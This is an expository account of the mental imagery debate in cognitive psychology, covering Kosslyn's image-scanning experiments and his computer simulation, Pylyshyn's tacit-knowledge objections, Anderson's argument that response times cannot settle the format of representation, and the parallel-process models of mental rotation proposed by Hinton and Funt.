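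The researchers then gave a control group the same map and again had them focus on one object first. These students only had to decide, as quickly as they could, whether the second object was on the map. The correlation between distance and response time fell to 0.09. Distance should have affected this group too if people stored the island as a network of facts, with more links between objects that are further apart, and always searched that network to find an object.

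However, the control students didn't have to consult an image and also weren't told to imagine something travelling, so the result can't show whether consulting an image or following that instruction produces the distance effect. Pylyshyn argued that the instruction does, in line with his objection to the rotation experiments.

One more group provides some evidence against that argument. These students zoomed in on the first object until it filled their image. The researchers told them to make sure they could "see" the second object before responding, but did not mention a speck or scanning. Kosslyn and colleagues had thought the distance effect might vanish because the two objects were no longer in view together, but response time still correlated with distance at 0.89.

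Zooming in should increase the distance between objects, so students who zoomed in should have been slower than those who scanned the whole map. They averaged 1.69 seconds against 1.43, but the difference was not significant. The researchers suggested that imagining a flying speck might take more effort than shifting attention, or that people scan faster across larger images.

The final experiment used drawings of faces to test the effect of size. Students studied a face, covered it up, and then learned whether to picture it at full size, at half size or so large that only the mouth was visible. They focused on the mouth of the imagined face, then mentally glanced up to check whether the eyes were light or dark. They took longer when the eyes were further from the mouth and when the imagined face was larger. Since they didn't know the size while studying the face, the effect of size can't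 come from how they memorised it.

The exact times fitted less well. At half size, each additional 2.54 centimetres on the drawing added 109 milliseconds to correct "yes" responses. At full size the distance doubles, so the extra time should also have doubled if students scanned at a constant speed, but it did not. The researchers then assumed that students had halved the area of the face instead of its length, but that prediction also failed. The average of the two predictions did fit, but they chose it after seeing the data. The experiment is good evidence that the size of an image affects response times, but weak evidence that people scan an image at a constant speed.

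Borst and Kosslyn (2008) found that response times rose with distance at similar rates whether people scanned imagined or visible patterns, although people scanned more slowly when they had to construct the image from long-term memory.

### Rabbits, elephants and the edge of an image

Kosslyn expected small mental images to be harder to examine than large ones, just as small objects are. One way to test this is to tell people what size to imagine an animal. *On Retrieving Information from Visual Images* also describes a less direct test, in which people pictured a rabbit next to an elephant or a fly, with both animals in proportion. The rabbit had to be small beside the elephant, and people took longer to find its ears than when it was beside the fly. The result reversed when Kosslyn asked for tiny elephants or enormous flies, so the elephant itself wasn't the cause.

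People also took longer to search an image that contained more things. They were slower to find part of an imagined animal when they pictured a grid of 16 squares on a wall beside it than when the grid had 4.

This finding could also be explained without mental pictures. People might store a list of facts about each animal and retrieve more of them when asked for a large image, because they expect to need more detail. Any given fact would then be more likely to be ready when they were asked about it. To test this, Kosslyn compared parts such as a cat's claws and its head. People associate cats more strongly with claws than with heads, so claws should be nearer the top of the list, but the head is bigger. People were faster for the claws when they answered without instructions to use imagery, and faster for the head when they had to find the part on an image.

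This is some of the best evidence in the programme. The question and the correct answer were the same in both conditions, and only the method changed, yet the order of the response times reversed. This reversal supports the claim that people can use images to reach an answer. It also indicates that they often don't, since their faster answers without the instructions seem to have come from something more like a list.

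Kosslyn also tried to find the edge of the image. Kosslyn, Pinker and colleagues (1979) describe how people imagined an object in the distance and then imagined walking towards it until it "overflowed" and they could no longer see all of it at once. They stopped there and estimated how far away it seemed. An object of length *s* at a distance *d* takes up a visual angle of

*α* = 2 arctan(*s*/2*d*).

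If images have a maximum angle, then the distance at which an object overflows should be proportional to its size:

*d* = *s* / (2 tan(*α*/2)).

If the maximum angle were 20 degrees, for instance, a rabbit 30 centimetres long would overflow at about 85 centimetres and an elephant 3 metres long at 8.5 metres. Larger objects did overflow at greater distances, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.98. When people imagined pictures they had just seen, the angle stayed roughly constant. When they imagined animals from a name alone, the angle was sometimes smaller for larger animals.

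These distances are weaker evidence than the response times for cats' heads and claws, because they are people's own estimates, and people could have used their everyday knowledge that a large object fills the view from farther away than a small one. However, Kosslyn and colleagues also got similar angles by having people show the size of an image with their hands and by timing how long they took to scan the longest line that fitted inside an image.

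### A program for drawing images

Kosslyn compared a mental image to the picture on a cathode ray tube, the screen computers used at the time. The program that produces such a picture contains instructions and data that look nothing like it. Similarly, people might store information about a horse in an abstract form and use it to generate a temporary display. Earlier AI models of imagery had no such display. By 1979, Kosslyn and colleagues had built a working simulation based on this comparison.

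Before writing it, they needed to know whether people retrieve an image whole or put it together from parts. In one experiment, people saw 18 letters in a rectangular array. After removing it, the experimenter described it either as "three rows of six" or as "six columns of three". People later took longer to picture the array if they had heard the second description, which has more units. Since the description came only after everyone had seen the same letters, they seem to have used it to construct the image. In another experiment, people took longer to picture a drawing of an animal if they had first seen its parts spread over five pages instead of one.

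The program therefore has two kinds of long-term file. One records what an object looks like as a list of points, each with a distance *r* from an origin and an angle *θ*. The other holds facts in propositional form, including what parts the object has, where they attach, roughly how large the object is and what category it belongs to. It also holds instructions for recognising a part, such as a series of tests for lines that meet in a certain way.

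The display is a grid of cells that the program fills in to depict the object. It stands for what Kosslyn and colleagues called the *visual buffer*, a short-term store that they thought people also use in seeing. It is a depictive representation, like the grid that showed the tilted R.

They gave the matrix properties that match their results. It has a limited number of cells, so small patterns lose detail and large ones run off the edge. They made the pattern strongest at the centre and weaker towards the edge because people reported a smaller maximum size when the experimenter defined overflow more strictly. The pattern also starts to fade as soon as it appears, so the program has to keep refreshing it. If there is too much to refresh, some parts vanish before the program gets back to them.

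Three procedures generate the pattern. PICTURE reads a list of points and fills in the corresponding cells. To draw an object at position (*x*₀, *y*₀), enlarged *k* times and tilted by an angle *φ*, it in effect calculates

*x* = *x*₀ + *kr* cos(*θ* + *φ*) and *y* = *y*₀ + *kr* sin(*θ* + *φ*)

for every point. FIND searches the matrix for a part by running the tests that describe it. PUT adds a new part, using FIND to locate the place where it attaches and PICTURE to draw it there. A supervising procedure, IMAGE, decides whether to add details at all.

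A procedure called LOOKFOR inspects the pattern. It calculates the best scale for seeing the part in question and can then call other procedures to change the pattern. ZOOM moves the points outwards from the centre, and PAN moves them inwards. SCAN slides the pattern across the matrix to bring a different region to the centre, and ROTATE moves the points around a pivot. All four work in small steps, so a bigger change takes longer.

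### Are a horse's knees higher than the tip of its tail?

Kosslyn and colleagues mention this as a question that people say they can answer only by picturing a horse. They work through the example of a chair with a cushion, but the same procedures would apply to the horse roughly as follows.

1. IMAGE calls PICTURE, which reads the file for the horse's overall shape and draws a body, a head and four legs at a standard size.

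2. IMAGE looks through the facts about horses and learns that a horse has a tail attached to its rump. PUT calls FIND, which runs its tests for a rump and returns the rump's position in the matrix. PUT works out how big the tail should be on this particular horse, and PICTURE draws it hanging from that point.

3. LOOKFOR turns to the knees. If they are too small to make out, it calls ZOOM to enlarge the horse a little at a time. More details can go in as there is room for them. FIND then runs its tests for a knee, perhaps looking for a bulge partway down a leg, and returns a position.

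4. LOOKFOR turns to the tip of the tail. If ZOOM has pushed the tail off the edge, it calls PAN to bring it back, and FIND returns its position. The knees and the tail must be at the same scale when the program compares them, so it may have to find the knees again.

5. The program compares the two heights. If the knees are 14 rows up from the bottom of the matrix and the tip of the tail is 9 rows up, the knees are higher.

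The program works out that a horse's knees are higher than the tip of its tail by drawing the parts together and measuring, since the files don't state this fact. This is a concrete version of the reply to Sartre's and Wittgenstein's doubts about learning from images.

The program uses a mental model to answer the question, but the matrix changes only when the view changes, and the program doesn't simulate anything the horse might do. A question that would call for such a simulation is whether the tail would touch the ground if the horse sat down.

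### What the program adds to the rotation findings

The matrix offers a reason why people would need to turn an object at all, which the rotation findings don't explain. A pattern of cells can only show an R at a particular tilt and size, so the program has to turn a tilted R upright before comparing it with an upright one stored in memory. A propositional representation can record the tilt as a separate statement, which a comparison of shapes could ignore.

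The program also treats rotation, scanning and changes of size as the same sort of operation, which explains why all three take longer when the change is greater. It predicts that people should turn large images more slowly than small ones, because ROTATE has to process more cells at each step when the pattern is larger. The rotation findings alone don't imply this difference, but Kosslyn and colleagues reported that their early data pointed to it.

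It is less clear that the program has to turn images gradually. PICTURE can draw an R at any tilt straight from its file, so the program could erase the tilted R and draw an upright one. Kosslyn and colleagues called this a "blink" transformation, as opposed to a "shift" through small steps. Cooper and Shepard's preparation experiment left the same possibility open.

They sensibly preferred small steps because the program can check after each one whether it has gone far enough, and because small distortions are easier to clean up than large ones. These reasons explain why a designer might build the program this way, but the experiments suggest that people can both shift an image gradually and blink to a new one. People changing the size of an image were generally slower if told to blink. When scanning, they were faster to shift over short distances and faster to blink over long ones. Cooper's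 interrupted rotations remain better evidence for intermediate states than the program is.

Kosslyn and colleagues also chose their account of scanning partly for convenience. In their 1978 paper, they considered the idea that attention moves over a stationary image, like a spotlight over a billboard. They preferred the idea that the image moves under a fixed focus of attention, because it fitted the simulation more neatly and because many people say they can scan all the way round an imagined room, which would take a moving spotlight off the edge of the image. Both versions predict that scanning longer distances takes longer.

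A more serious difficulty is that the matrix is flat. ROTATE can turn a letter on the page, but it can't turn a cube figure in depth, as Shepard and Metzler's participants did, because moving dots around a pivot never reveals a new face. Pinker and Kosslyn themselves found that the time people take to scan an imagined scene depends on the three-dimensional distances between objects. The program would also need a representation of solid objects, and that representation, rather than the matrix, might do much of the processing.

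The program's success with the existing results is also weak evidence, because its designers kept changing it to fit them. Kosslyn and colleagues acknowledged this, and argued that early in a theory's development, the test should be whether researchers can keep extending a model to cover new findings without undoing earlier fixes. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a model is worth pursuing, but a different model could also pass it.

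The response times don't even establish that there is a matrix. The horse's files give the distance and angle of every point, and the facts include where the tail attaches. A program could use this information to calculate and compare the heights of the knees and the tail without drawing anything. A programmer could match the human data by making the program take longer over long distances and small parts. Kosslyn and colleagues thought such additions contrived, but Hinton replied in 1979 that imagery doesn't need an array of cells. Kosslyn and colleagues also suggested that the buffer was probably the part of the cortex that supports normal visual experience, which researchers could eventually check by looking at the brain.

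## Do the results reflect how imagery works, or what people know about the world?

Kosslyn took the scanning times as evidence that mental images have distances. Pylyshyn thought people know how long it takes to look across a real map and make the imagined scan last about as long. He began criticising picture-like accounts of imagery in 1973, and he and Kosslyn were still arguing about them in 2003.

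In *Mental imagery: In search of a theory*, Pylyshyn (2002) accepts that people experience mental images and often solve problems by simulating a situation. But he thinks the simulation relies on tacit knowledge, which is what people know about how things look and behave but cannot state. If he is right, the response times are evidence of what people know, not of the medium in which images appear.

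### An imagined ball

One of Pylyshyn's examples is a baseball hit into the air. Nearly everyone can imagine its roughly parabolic path, though few people could calculate it. He concludes that the imagined ball curves because the person remembers how balls fly and makes it do so, rather than because imagery has something like the laws of motion built into it. His reason is that people can just as easily imagine the ball sailing off into the sky, or getting from one place to another without passing through the places in between.

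The same reasoning applies to timing. A real ball dropped from a height *h* takes

*t* = √(2*h*/*g*)

to land, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about one second from 5 metres and two seconds from 20 metres. Someone who believes that balls fall at a steady speed would expect the 20-metre drop to take four times as long as the 5-metre drop. On Pylyshyn's account, people who imagine the two drops will produce times that match their own beliefs about falling, whether or not the beliefs are true. He makes a similar point about imagining a performance of the *Minute Waltz*. If it doesn't take about a minute, the person hasn't imagined what the experimenter asked for.

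Pylyshyn contrasts tacit knowledge with *cognitive architecture*, the fixed machinery of the mind, which doesn't change when a person learns a fact or adopts a new goal. He illustrates the difference with a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after two long-short pairs. The pulses spell English words in Morse code, and the pattern is the spelling rule "i before e except after c". Studying the box's wiring therefore wouldn't explain the pattern, and the same box would produce a different one if it were sending Polish.

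He also proposes what he calls a null hypothesis, that thinking in images uses the same kind of representation as any other reasoning and differs only in being about how things look. He admits that he doesn't believe this in his "heart of hearts", but he offers it as a challenge because he thinks nobody has yet managed to say what else is different about images.

### Do the times change with people's beliefs?

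Pylyshyn's test for tacit knowledge is *cognitive penetrability*. A process is cognitively penetrable if it changes with a person's beliefs and goals in a way that can be rationally explained. Suppose people imagine a yellow filter over a blue one. Real filters overlapped this way let green light through. Kosslyn had suggested that the imagined colour depends on how images encode colour. But people who don't know how filters combine generally get the answer wrong, and Pylyshyn expects that teaching them would change the colour they imagine.

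The test is more informative when the lesson changes the imagined colour, because that means knowledge was at least partly responsible for the colour. If the colour stays the same, the person might be holding on to an old belief.

In 1981 Pylyshyn reported two experiments that applied the test to scanning. In one, he and Liam Bannon put lights on a real map and let people switch them on and off. Whenever a light came on in one place, the previous one went out. People then imagined the map and pressed a button when they could "see" the newly lit place. The distance between the two places did not affect how long they took.

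One objection is that nobody had asked the participants to scan. Pylyshyn replied that this was the point, since people can imagine hopping between places as easily as crossing the space between them. He agreed with critics that the experiments "only demonstrate the obvious", and wondered why, if so, psychologists had made so much of scanning.

In the other experiment, people had to get information from the image. They memorised a map, focused on one place, such as a church, and then heard the name of another, such as a beach. They had to give the compass direction from the beach back to the church. This required them to consider the map from the beach, but the task drew no attention to how they shifted their focus there. The distance between the two places again had no effect.

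The compass experiment is more persuasive because it didn't involve imagining an event that happens instantly, as the lights experiment did. But both experiments found no difference, and Pylyshyn's 2002 account gives no response times or numbers of participants for either, so it is hard to judge how large an effect they could have missed.

If an image has distances as a paper map does, getting from the church to the beach should involve crossing the space between them. Pylyshyn's results suggest that people don't have to cross it, but they don't show that distance is irrelevant when people do scan. Similarly, telephoning a friend takes no longer when the friend lives further away, but walking to the friend's house does, whatever the walker believes. Kosslyn and his co-authors replied in much the same way in 2003, saying they had never claimed that people always scan, only that scanning takes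 longer over greater distances.

Pylyshyn answered that if people can also jump between points in an image, somebody has to explain when distance will matter. He suggested that it matters when people think the task includes imagining a scan. He added that people who choose to scan can do it quickly or slowly, or turn back halfway.

The comparison with walking suggests a better test. People have a top walking speed, so researchers could check whether scanning also has a speed limit that stays the same when people's beliefs change. If it does, that limit is probably part of the architecture. Kosslyn's participants were supposed to move the black speck as fast as they could, and Shepard and Metzler's said they couldn't turn the objects faster than a certain speed, but Pylyshyn didn't look for a speed limit in either of his experiments.

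Pylyshyn also objected to how Kosslyn's computer program treated distance. A computer can read the cells of a matrix in any order, so the program's scanning procedure visits the cells in between only because its designers wrote it that way. In Pylyshyn's view, either images are laid out in real space in the brain, where distance does limit movement, or their "distance" is a rule that a theorist adds, which would work equally well with a list of sentences.

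### Where tacit knowledge is a weaker explanation

Tacit knowledge easily explains Kosslyn's findings about size. People know they can see less detail on a small object, so someone who imagines a tiny mouse may leave out the whiskers. Pylyshyn suggested comparing a large, blurred image with a small, sharp one. He knew of nobody who had tried this, but he thought the outcome was obvious, because an image whose details were easy to report wouldn't count as blurred.

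In 1972, Roger Shepard and Christine Feng showed people a flat pattern of squares with arrows on two of the edges. People imagined folding the pattern up and said whether the arrows would meet. They took longer when real paper would have needed more folds. Pylyshyn thinks this is because people know what a single fold does and have to apply that knowledge once for each fold, which they could do without mental pictures. For the same reason, most people can find the fourth letter after M only by reciting N, O, P, Q.

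More surprisingly, he thinks beliefs probably don't alter the effect of angle in mental rotation, and that the results are "not a candidate for a straightforward tacit knowledge explanation". He attributes them instead to the amount of computation the task requires and the limits of working memory.

These examples show that Pylyshyn uses "simulate" for two different things. Someone who estimates how long a speck should take to cross a map, and waits that long before pressing a button, learns nothing from the simulation. Someone who folds an imagined pattern one square at a time gets an answer they didn't have before. Only the second person is using a mental model in Craik's sense, and Pylyshyn's argument doesn't challenge that use of models.

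### Experiments that never mentioned scanning

Some critics suspected that participants were helping the experimenters. *Mental extrapolation in patterns constructed from memory* (Pinker, Choate and Finke, 1984) cites several papers from 1979 to 1983, including one by Margaret Intons-Peterson, which argued that people could work out the purpose of a scanning experiment from the instructions or the experimenter's behaviour, and then time their responses to fit. Pylyshyn took this risk seriously but kept it separate from his own argument, which assumes that people are honestly trying to imagine what they would see.

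In 1982, Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker designed a task that avoids both problems. People saw a few dots for several seconds and then a blank field. An arrow then appeared in an unexpected place, and they had to say as quickly as possible whether it pointed at any of the dots. The instructions didn't mention images, scanning or movement. Even so, response times rose linearly with the distance from the arrow to the dot, at about the same rate as in the earlier scanning experiments.

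People could do this task without scanning, by comparing the direction of the arrow with the direction of each dot, which should take no longer for a distant dot. Finke and Pinker (1983), in *Directional scanning of remembered visual patterns*, found that people took longer for more distant dots when they didn't know in advance where the arrow would appear, and nearly all of these people reported scanning an image. When people learned the arrow's location early enough to work out the directions beforehand, distance no longer affected their response times.

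This offers another explanation for Pylyshyn's compass experiment. People focusing on the church might already have worked out the directions of the other places from there, and then needed only to reverse one of them. They would have been using a different method, so their times wouldn't show how long scanning takes.

Pinker and colleagues then checked that the effect didn't depend on a brief visual trace of the dots. They tested 45 students, with a delay of 0, 2 or 10 seconds between the dots and the arrow. Leaving out the cases where the arrow's tip was right at the dot, the average time to answer "yes" correctly was

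*T* ≈ 1,011 + 19*d* milliseconds,

where *d* is the distance in centimetres. A dot 12 centimetres away took about 200 milliseconds longer than one 1.5 centimetres away. The effect was still there after a 10-second delay.

At zero distance, people were unexpectedly slow and made many errors. Pinker and colleagues think this is because people don't remember a dot's position exactly. In their account, the region that counts as "in front of the arrow" is a wedge, narrow near the arrow and wider further away, so a small error in memory can put a nearby dot outside it but rarely matters for a distant one. Consistent with this, errors for dots 1.5 centimetres away increased with the delay, as they should if memory for position gets worse, while errors for dots more than 3 centimetres away hardly varied.

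The slow responses also helped test whether people were producing the results they expected. When Pinker and colleagues described the task to people who hadn't done it, these people couldn't predict the pattern of results. Pylyshyn objected that people did predict that distant dots would take longer, and missed only the slowness at the shortest distance. Finke and Pinker hadn't foreseen that either, and he thought it came from a different mechanism, such as crowding. This is a fair criticism of the prediction test, but it doesn't explain why people who weren't told to imagine movement behaved as if something were moving.

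Pylyshyn's better reply is that people may be using the visible screen. Someone can think "the dot was beside that speck" and then shift attention across the screen to the speck, so the distance they scan is on the screen rather than in an image. Pinker and colleagues tested this by describing the arrows with coordinates while people kept their eyes closed, and concluded that people can scan an image built entirely from memory. Pylyshyn thinks that people might still rely on a recent memory of their surroundings, or on a sense of where things are around them. This is possible, but it makes his explanation harder to test.

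### Does anything move through the image?

Even if people scan, their attention might jump between a few places instead of moving continuously. Pylyshyn describes testing this with Jonathan Cohen in 1999. In a dark room, people watched a small square disappear behind an apparent surface and imagined it continuing to move. It then reappeared briefly, and they judged whether it was early or late. They did better when they knew where it would reappear, and when visible dots marked the path.

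Pylyshyn concludes that people pick out places along the path, calculate when the square should reach each one and then think "now it is here". That would explain the result, but the dots might equally help someone track a smoothly moving image, as lane markings help a driver judge speed.

Evidence from an after-effect is harder to reconcile with smooth motion. In 1995 David Gilden and colleagues had people stare at a moving texture for 150 seconds and then imagine a point crossing the same area. A real point seems to move more slowly afterwards, in whichever direction it moves. The imagined point slowed down when it moved in the same direction as the texture but sped up when it moved the other way. Gilden and colleagues recognised that this would be expected if people imagined the point at a series of fixed positions. If so, the process would still have intermediate states, as Cooper's interrupted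 rotations suggest, but with gaps between them.

### Kosslyn's replies

Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002), in *Mental imagery doesn't work like that*, argue that tacit knowledge isn't a complete explanation of imagery and may not be an explanation at all. They mainly object that showing how knowledge *might* produce a result doesn't show that it did. Unless Pylyshyn can establish separately what people know, he can credit them with whatever knowledge the result requires. Kosslyn and his colleagues cite a 1985 study by Michel Denis and Maryvonne Carfantan in which people often failed to predict the results of imagery experiments.

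Pylyshyn replies that such studies test people's theories of psychology. A person can know what it is like to look across a map without being able to predict the results of an experiment about it. He is right, but this does not answer Kosslyn's complaint. An experimenter would still need another way to find out what people know, preferably before the imagery experiment begins.

Kosslyn and his co-authors also say tacit knowledge is a theory about the content of thoughts, while the dispute is about their format. People might store what they know about maps in a depictive form. Pylyshyn agrees that they might, but says the format would then not explain the scanning times. He says the knowledge "could be encoded in protein molecules" as far as the scanning data are concerned.

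To show that content is enough to produce a delay, he asks readers to imagine that looking from one place to another takes longer if there is a river between them. They can do this easily, which means people can add a delay if they want to. But it doesn't explain where the delay comes from when nobody has suggested one, as in the arrow experiments.

Kosslyn and colleagues make a stronger case about the value of cognitive penetrability. They accept that knowledge influences imagery but deny that it must therefore explain all of imagery's properties. Similarly, a person's beliefs influence where they look, but their eyes still limit what they see. Kosslyn and colleagues also note that their theory predicted many findings that Pylyshyn explained only afterwards. In 2003 they went further and called his view "nihilistic", arguing that it led to no testable predictions. This seems too harsh, because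 the lights and compass experiments tested a prediction he had made.

### Can an image tell people something new?

A drawing often contains shapes its maker didn't have in mind. If a mental image is like a drawing, people should be able to find such shapes in it. In 1985 Deborah Chambers and Daniel Reisberg tested this with ambiguous figures, such as one that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (Finke, Pinker and Farah, 1989) describes the results. People practised on other ambiguous figures, looked at a new one, and then tried to see its other interpretation in their mental image. Nobody succeeded, not even people with vivid imagery. But when they drew the figure from memory, they could see the other interpretation in their drawing.

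The drawings show that people had kept enough information about the shape. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that an image comes with an interpretation, and people can't remove it to look at the bare shape.

Finke and colleagues gave people an easier task. If someone imagines a capital D on its side and puts it on top of a J, the result looks like an umbrella. In their first experiment, twelve students closed their eyes and mentally combined six pairs of familiar shapes, such as an H with an X on top. They reported any new shapes they noticed, then drew the combined figure and looked for more. The experimenter didn't know what the study was meant to show, a precaution that Intons-Peterson had recommended.

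With their eyes closed, the students reported 120 new geometric shapes, such as triangles, and 39 letters, numbers or familiar objects, such as a tilted hourglass. They had combined the shapes correctly on 68 of the 72 trials. When they looked at their drawings, they found only 11 more geometric shapes but 31 more letters, numbers and objects. They had therefore found most of the geometric shapes in their images but missed many of the things that the figures could represent.

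Pylyshyn doesn't think these results require anyone to look at a mental image. Someone who knows that an umbrella has a curved top above a vertical stroke can infer the answer from a description of the two letters. He prefers an experiment by Peter Slezak, who had people memorise unfamiliar shapes and imagine turning them by 90 degrees. When the shapes are turned on paper, they are instantly recognisable as something else. None of Slezak's participants could recognise the turned shapes in their imagination, although they could draw the originals from memory and recognise the new shapes when they turned the drawings.

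Other results fall between these extremes. Mary Peterson found that between 30% and 65% of people could give new meanings to the parts of some ambiguous figures in imagery. Without a hint, people rarely changed which way a figure was facing, as they must to turn the duck into the rabbit. In vision, people change the direction of a figure more often than the meanings of its parts. Kosslyn and his co-authors think that people can reinterpret images if they have help with the limits of working memory. They cite evidence that people can picture a memorised drawing and say whether its lines meet in a T or a Y, a detail they probably hadn't noted when they memorised it.

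People can reach new conclusions using mental images, but they seem to do it less freely than when they look at a drawing. The claim that people think by simulation depends on these new conclusions, whether people see them in the image or infer them from a description.

### Results that remain awkward for each side

Pylyshyn has trouble explaining imagery effects that few people outside vision laboratories know about. For example, people see diagonal stripes less sharply than vertical or horizontal ones, and Kosslyn and his co-workers found the same difference in imagery. Pylyshyn concedes that tacit knowledge doesn't explain this effect, but he questions whether a depictive format predicts it either. Nothing about a grid of cells implies that diagonals should be less sharp. The effect suggests that imagery shares some mechanisms with vision, which is a weaker claim than Kosslyn's.

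An experiment that Finke reported in 1979 is also hard to explain by people's beliefs alone. People who wear prisms that shift their view sideways gradually correct their reaching, and they make errors in the opposite direction when they take the prisms off. Finke had people without prisms imagine their hidden hand in the wrong places. Their reaching changed in a similar way, though by less. When Finke told them that their hand wasn't where they imagined it, their reaching still followed the imagined position. If the results simply reflected people's beliefs, this information should have changed their reaching.

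Pylyshyn replies that adapting to prisms requires only a mismatch between where people attend and where they feel their hand is, not a picture. He also notes that people with vivid imagery adapted more even in a control condition without feedback, which suggests that some of them may have been responding to what they thought Finke wanted.

Mental images often lack properties that a display should have, which is a problem for Kosslyn's account. Pylyshyn suggests writing nine random letters in a three-by-three grid and then trying to read from memory along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. This is trivial on paper but very hard in imagery, though it should be easy if people can scan an image. Kosslyn and his co-authors can reply that images fade and working memory is limited, but people seemed able to scan between any two of the seven objects on the island map.

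They also say that colours fail to mix in imagery because colour mixing begins in the eye, which imagery doesn't use. In 2003 Pylyshyn objected that they relied on equally basic visual effects, such as the one with diagonal stripes, when those effects supported their theory. Without a principle for predicting which effects of vision should appear in imagery, Kosslyn's theory can be made to fit almost as many results after the fact as he accused Pylyshyn's of fitting.

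## Can the same reaction times arise without a rotating image?

By the late 1970s, each side in the imagery debate could explain most of the other side's results. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that this was bound to happen. Anderson, a Yale psychologist who had earlier defended a purely propositional theory of memory, concluded that response times alone could never show whether people imagine a turning letter with something like a picture or with a description. Other researchers have proposed specific ways to produce the same response times without turning a picture, and experiments can distinguish some of these.

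### Changing the format and the process together

A grid of cells affects behavior only through the processes that read it, so an experiment always tests a format together with the processes that use it. A theorist can therefore change the format and adjust the processes to keep the predicted reaction times the same.

To prove this, Anderson divided a theory into three processes. Encoding, *E*, turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation. Transformation, *T*, turns one representation into the next, and decoding, *D*, turns the last one into a response. Suppose a translation *f* turns every representation in the first format into one in a second format, and *f*⁻¹ turns it back. A theory that uses the second format can then have these processes:

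*E′*(*S*) = *f*(*E*(*S*))

*T′*(*J*) = *f*(*T*(*f*⁻¹(*J*)))

*D′*(*J*) = *D*(*f*⁻¹(*J*)),

where *J* is any representation in the second format. Whenever the first theory puts a person in state *I*, the second puts them in state *f*(*I*), and both produce the same response after the same number of steps. If matching steps take equal time, the response times are the same too.

The proof requires that the translation lose no information, so if one theory represents two stimuli differently, the other must as well. The second system also has to work fast enough to fit in the extra translations. Anderson thought this assumption was acceptable because nobody knew enough about the brain to rule it out.

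Anderson argued that the proof shows only that some suitable process exists for the second theory. That process could turn the description into a picture, rotate the picture and then describe the result, which may seem to reintroduce the rotating image. But he said there is usually a simpler process, and used the rotated letter R as his example.

In the picture version, a grid of ones and zeros depicts the tilted R. At each step a process turns the whole pattern by a small angle, until the letter is upright and can be compared with a stored R. In the propositional version, a list of statements describes the R as six joined line segments, with their lengths and the angles between them. Further statements give the directions of its main points. Turning the letter changes only these directions, so the process can simply add a small amount to an angle at each step.

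If each step covers 10 degrees and takes 28 milliseconds, both versions need 18 steps for an upside-down letter. They therefore take about half a second longer to respond to it than to an upright one, roughly the difference Cooper and Shepard had found.

Kosslyn and James Pomerantz objected that if people represent a letter as a description, there is no reason for them to turn it gradually. Turning it upside down should be especially easy, since that only requires swapping "left" with "right" and "top" with "bottom". But Kosslyn's program could also have redrawn the letter upside down in one step, so the small steps are an extra assumption in both theories.

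### Could simplicity or the brain settle it?

Kosslyn and colleagues replied that theories without images were "Rube Goldberg" contraptions that explained results only after they were known, a criticism they would later make of Pylyshyn's account too. Anderson had anticipated this reply. He agreed that a successful prediction is evidence for a theory, but held that it supports the theory's format and processes together. This seems right, though successful predictions are still a good reason for researchers to work with the theory that keeps yielding them.

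Simplicity also doesn't clearly favour pictures. A single format for everything people know would need only one set of laws, but several formats may be more efficient. The programming language LISP originally stored everything in lists, and its designers later added arrays and strings because lists handled some kinds of information so inefficiently. Anderson found this analogy persuasive and suspected that people have separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information. But he thought such arguments could show only that the formats differ, not what any of them is like.

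In a commentary on Kosslyn and colleagues, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird gave an example in which turning a description into a spatial layout loses information. Someone hears that a cup is to the right of a saucer, and that the saucer is to the left of a plate. The description leaves open whether the cup or the plate is further right, but a layout has to put each in a particular place. A person who stores only the layout can't recover what they were told. This limits how well one format can mimic the other, but it doesn't help tell them apart in rotation tasks, because a drawing of a tilted R leaves nothing comparable open.

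Brain evidence could show more clearly than reaction times whether people use mental images. Anderson accepted that if researchers found a grid of activity on the brain's surface that matched the picture of an object, it would be unreasonable to explain it away. The evidence available in 1978 was much less direct. It suggested that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left at verbal ones, but the right half might store propositions about how things look.

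Anderson's argument shows that a theory of rotation has equivalents in other formats that go through matching steps. It doesn't make all theories equivalent, because those with different steps can predict different reaction times.

### Why turn anything gradually?

In a commentary published alongside Johnson-Laird's, Hinton proposed a description that works in three dimensions. It is a network in which each node stands for an object or a part, and each link records how two parts are arranged in space. A separate set of numbers records where each part lies relative to the viewer. To imagine a rotation, a person gradually changes the numbers that would change if they watched the object turn.

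This also explains why people seem to zoom in on small images. If every stored number contains a slight error, the errors matter more when the object's parts are close together. Enlarging the imagined object moves its parts farther apart, which makes them easier to compare.

Hinton argued that people's difficulty regrouping the parts of a mental image supports his theory. Imagine an upright triangle and an upside-down one of the same size, whose tip rests on the middle of the upright triangle's base. People often find the diamond in the centre but miss two longer, slanting parallelograms, which are much easier to see on paper. They can easily imagine the triangles sliding apart vertically, but not the parallelograms sliding apart sideways, unless they think of the figure as parallelograms from the start. If people were shifting cells in a grid, neither movement should depend so much on how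 they had described the figure.

Hinton admitted that he didn't know why gradual changes should be easier than sudden ones, but he remarked that Kosslyn's grid would be better if each cell were a processor that could communicate only with its neighbours. *A Parallel-Process Model of Mental Rotation* (Funt, 1983) describes a program that works this way.

The program in effect places the object inside a hollow sphere, with 482 processors spread over the surface. Each processor stores the distance from the centre to any part of the object's surface that lies in its direction. To turn the object, the processors pass these distances on to their neighbours. In an arrangement of this size, neighbours are roughly 10 degrees apart. Since no message can skip a processor, half a turn takes at least 18 rounds or so, and a quarter turn half as many:

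*T* = *a* + *mθ*/*R*,

where *θ* is the angle of the turn, *R* the angle covered in one round, *m* the time a round takes and *a* the time for everything else. The straight line comes from the wiring, so Funt didn't need to add a rule that turns must be slow. The program also handles rotation in depth, which Kosslyn's flat grid could not. It works out the axis beforehand from the way the object's mass is distributed, because a search for the right axis would probably not take time in proportion to the angle.

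The program's other predictions are less successful. It should turn large and small objects equally fast, but Steven Shwartz found in 1979 that people took longer to mentally turn larger polygons, as Kosslyn's program implies. Funt noted that Shwartz's polygons were flat while the program's objects were solid, so this result may not refute the program. The program also has no way to slide an object sideways, so it doesn't explain why people take longer to imagine longer slides.

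Hinton's and Funt's accounts both involve gradual rotation, with intermediate states for the intermediate orientations. They show that this rotation doesn't require a picture.

### One part at a time

People might also turn an object in pieces. Someone comparing two cube figures could match one arm with its counterpart, work out how it has turned, and then check whether the same turn would line up the rest. If they turn *n* parts separately at speed *v*, then

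*T* = *a* + *nθ*/*v*.

This is still a straight line, but it gets steeper when the object has more parts to check.

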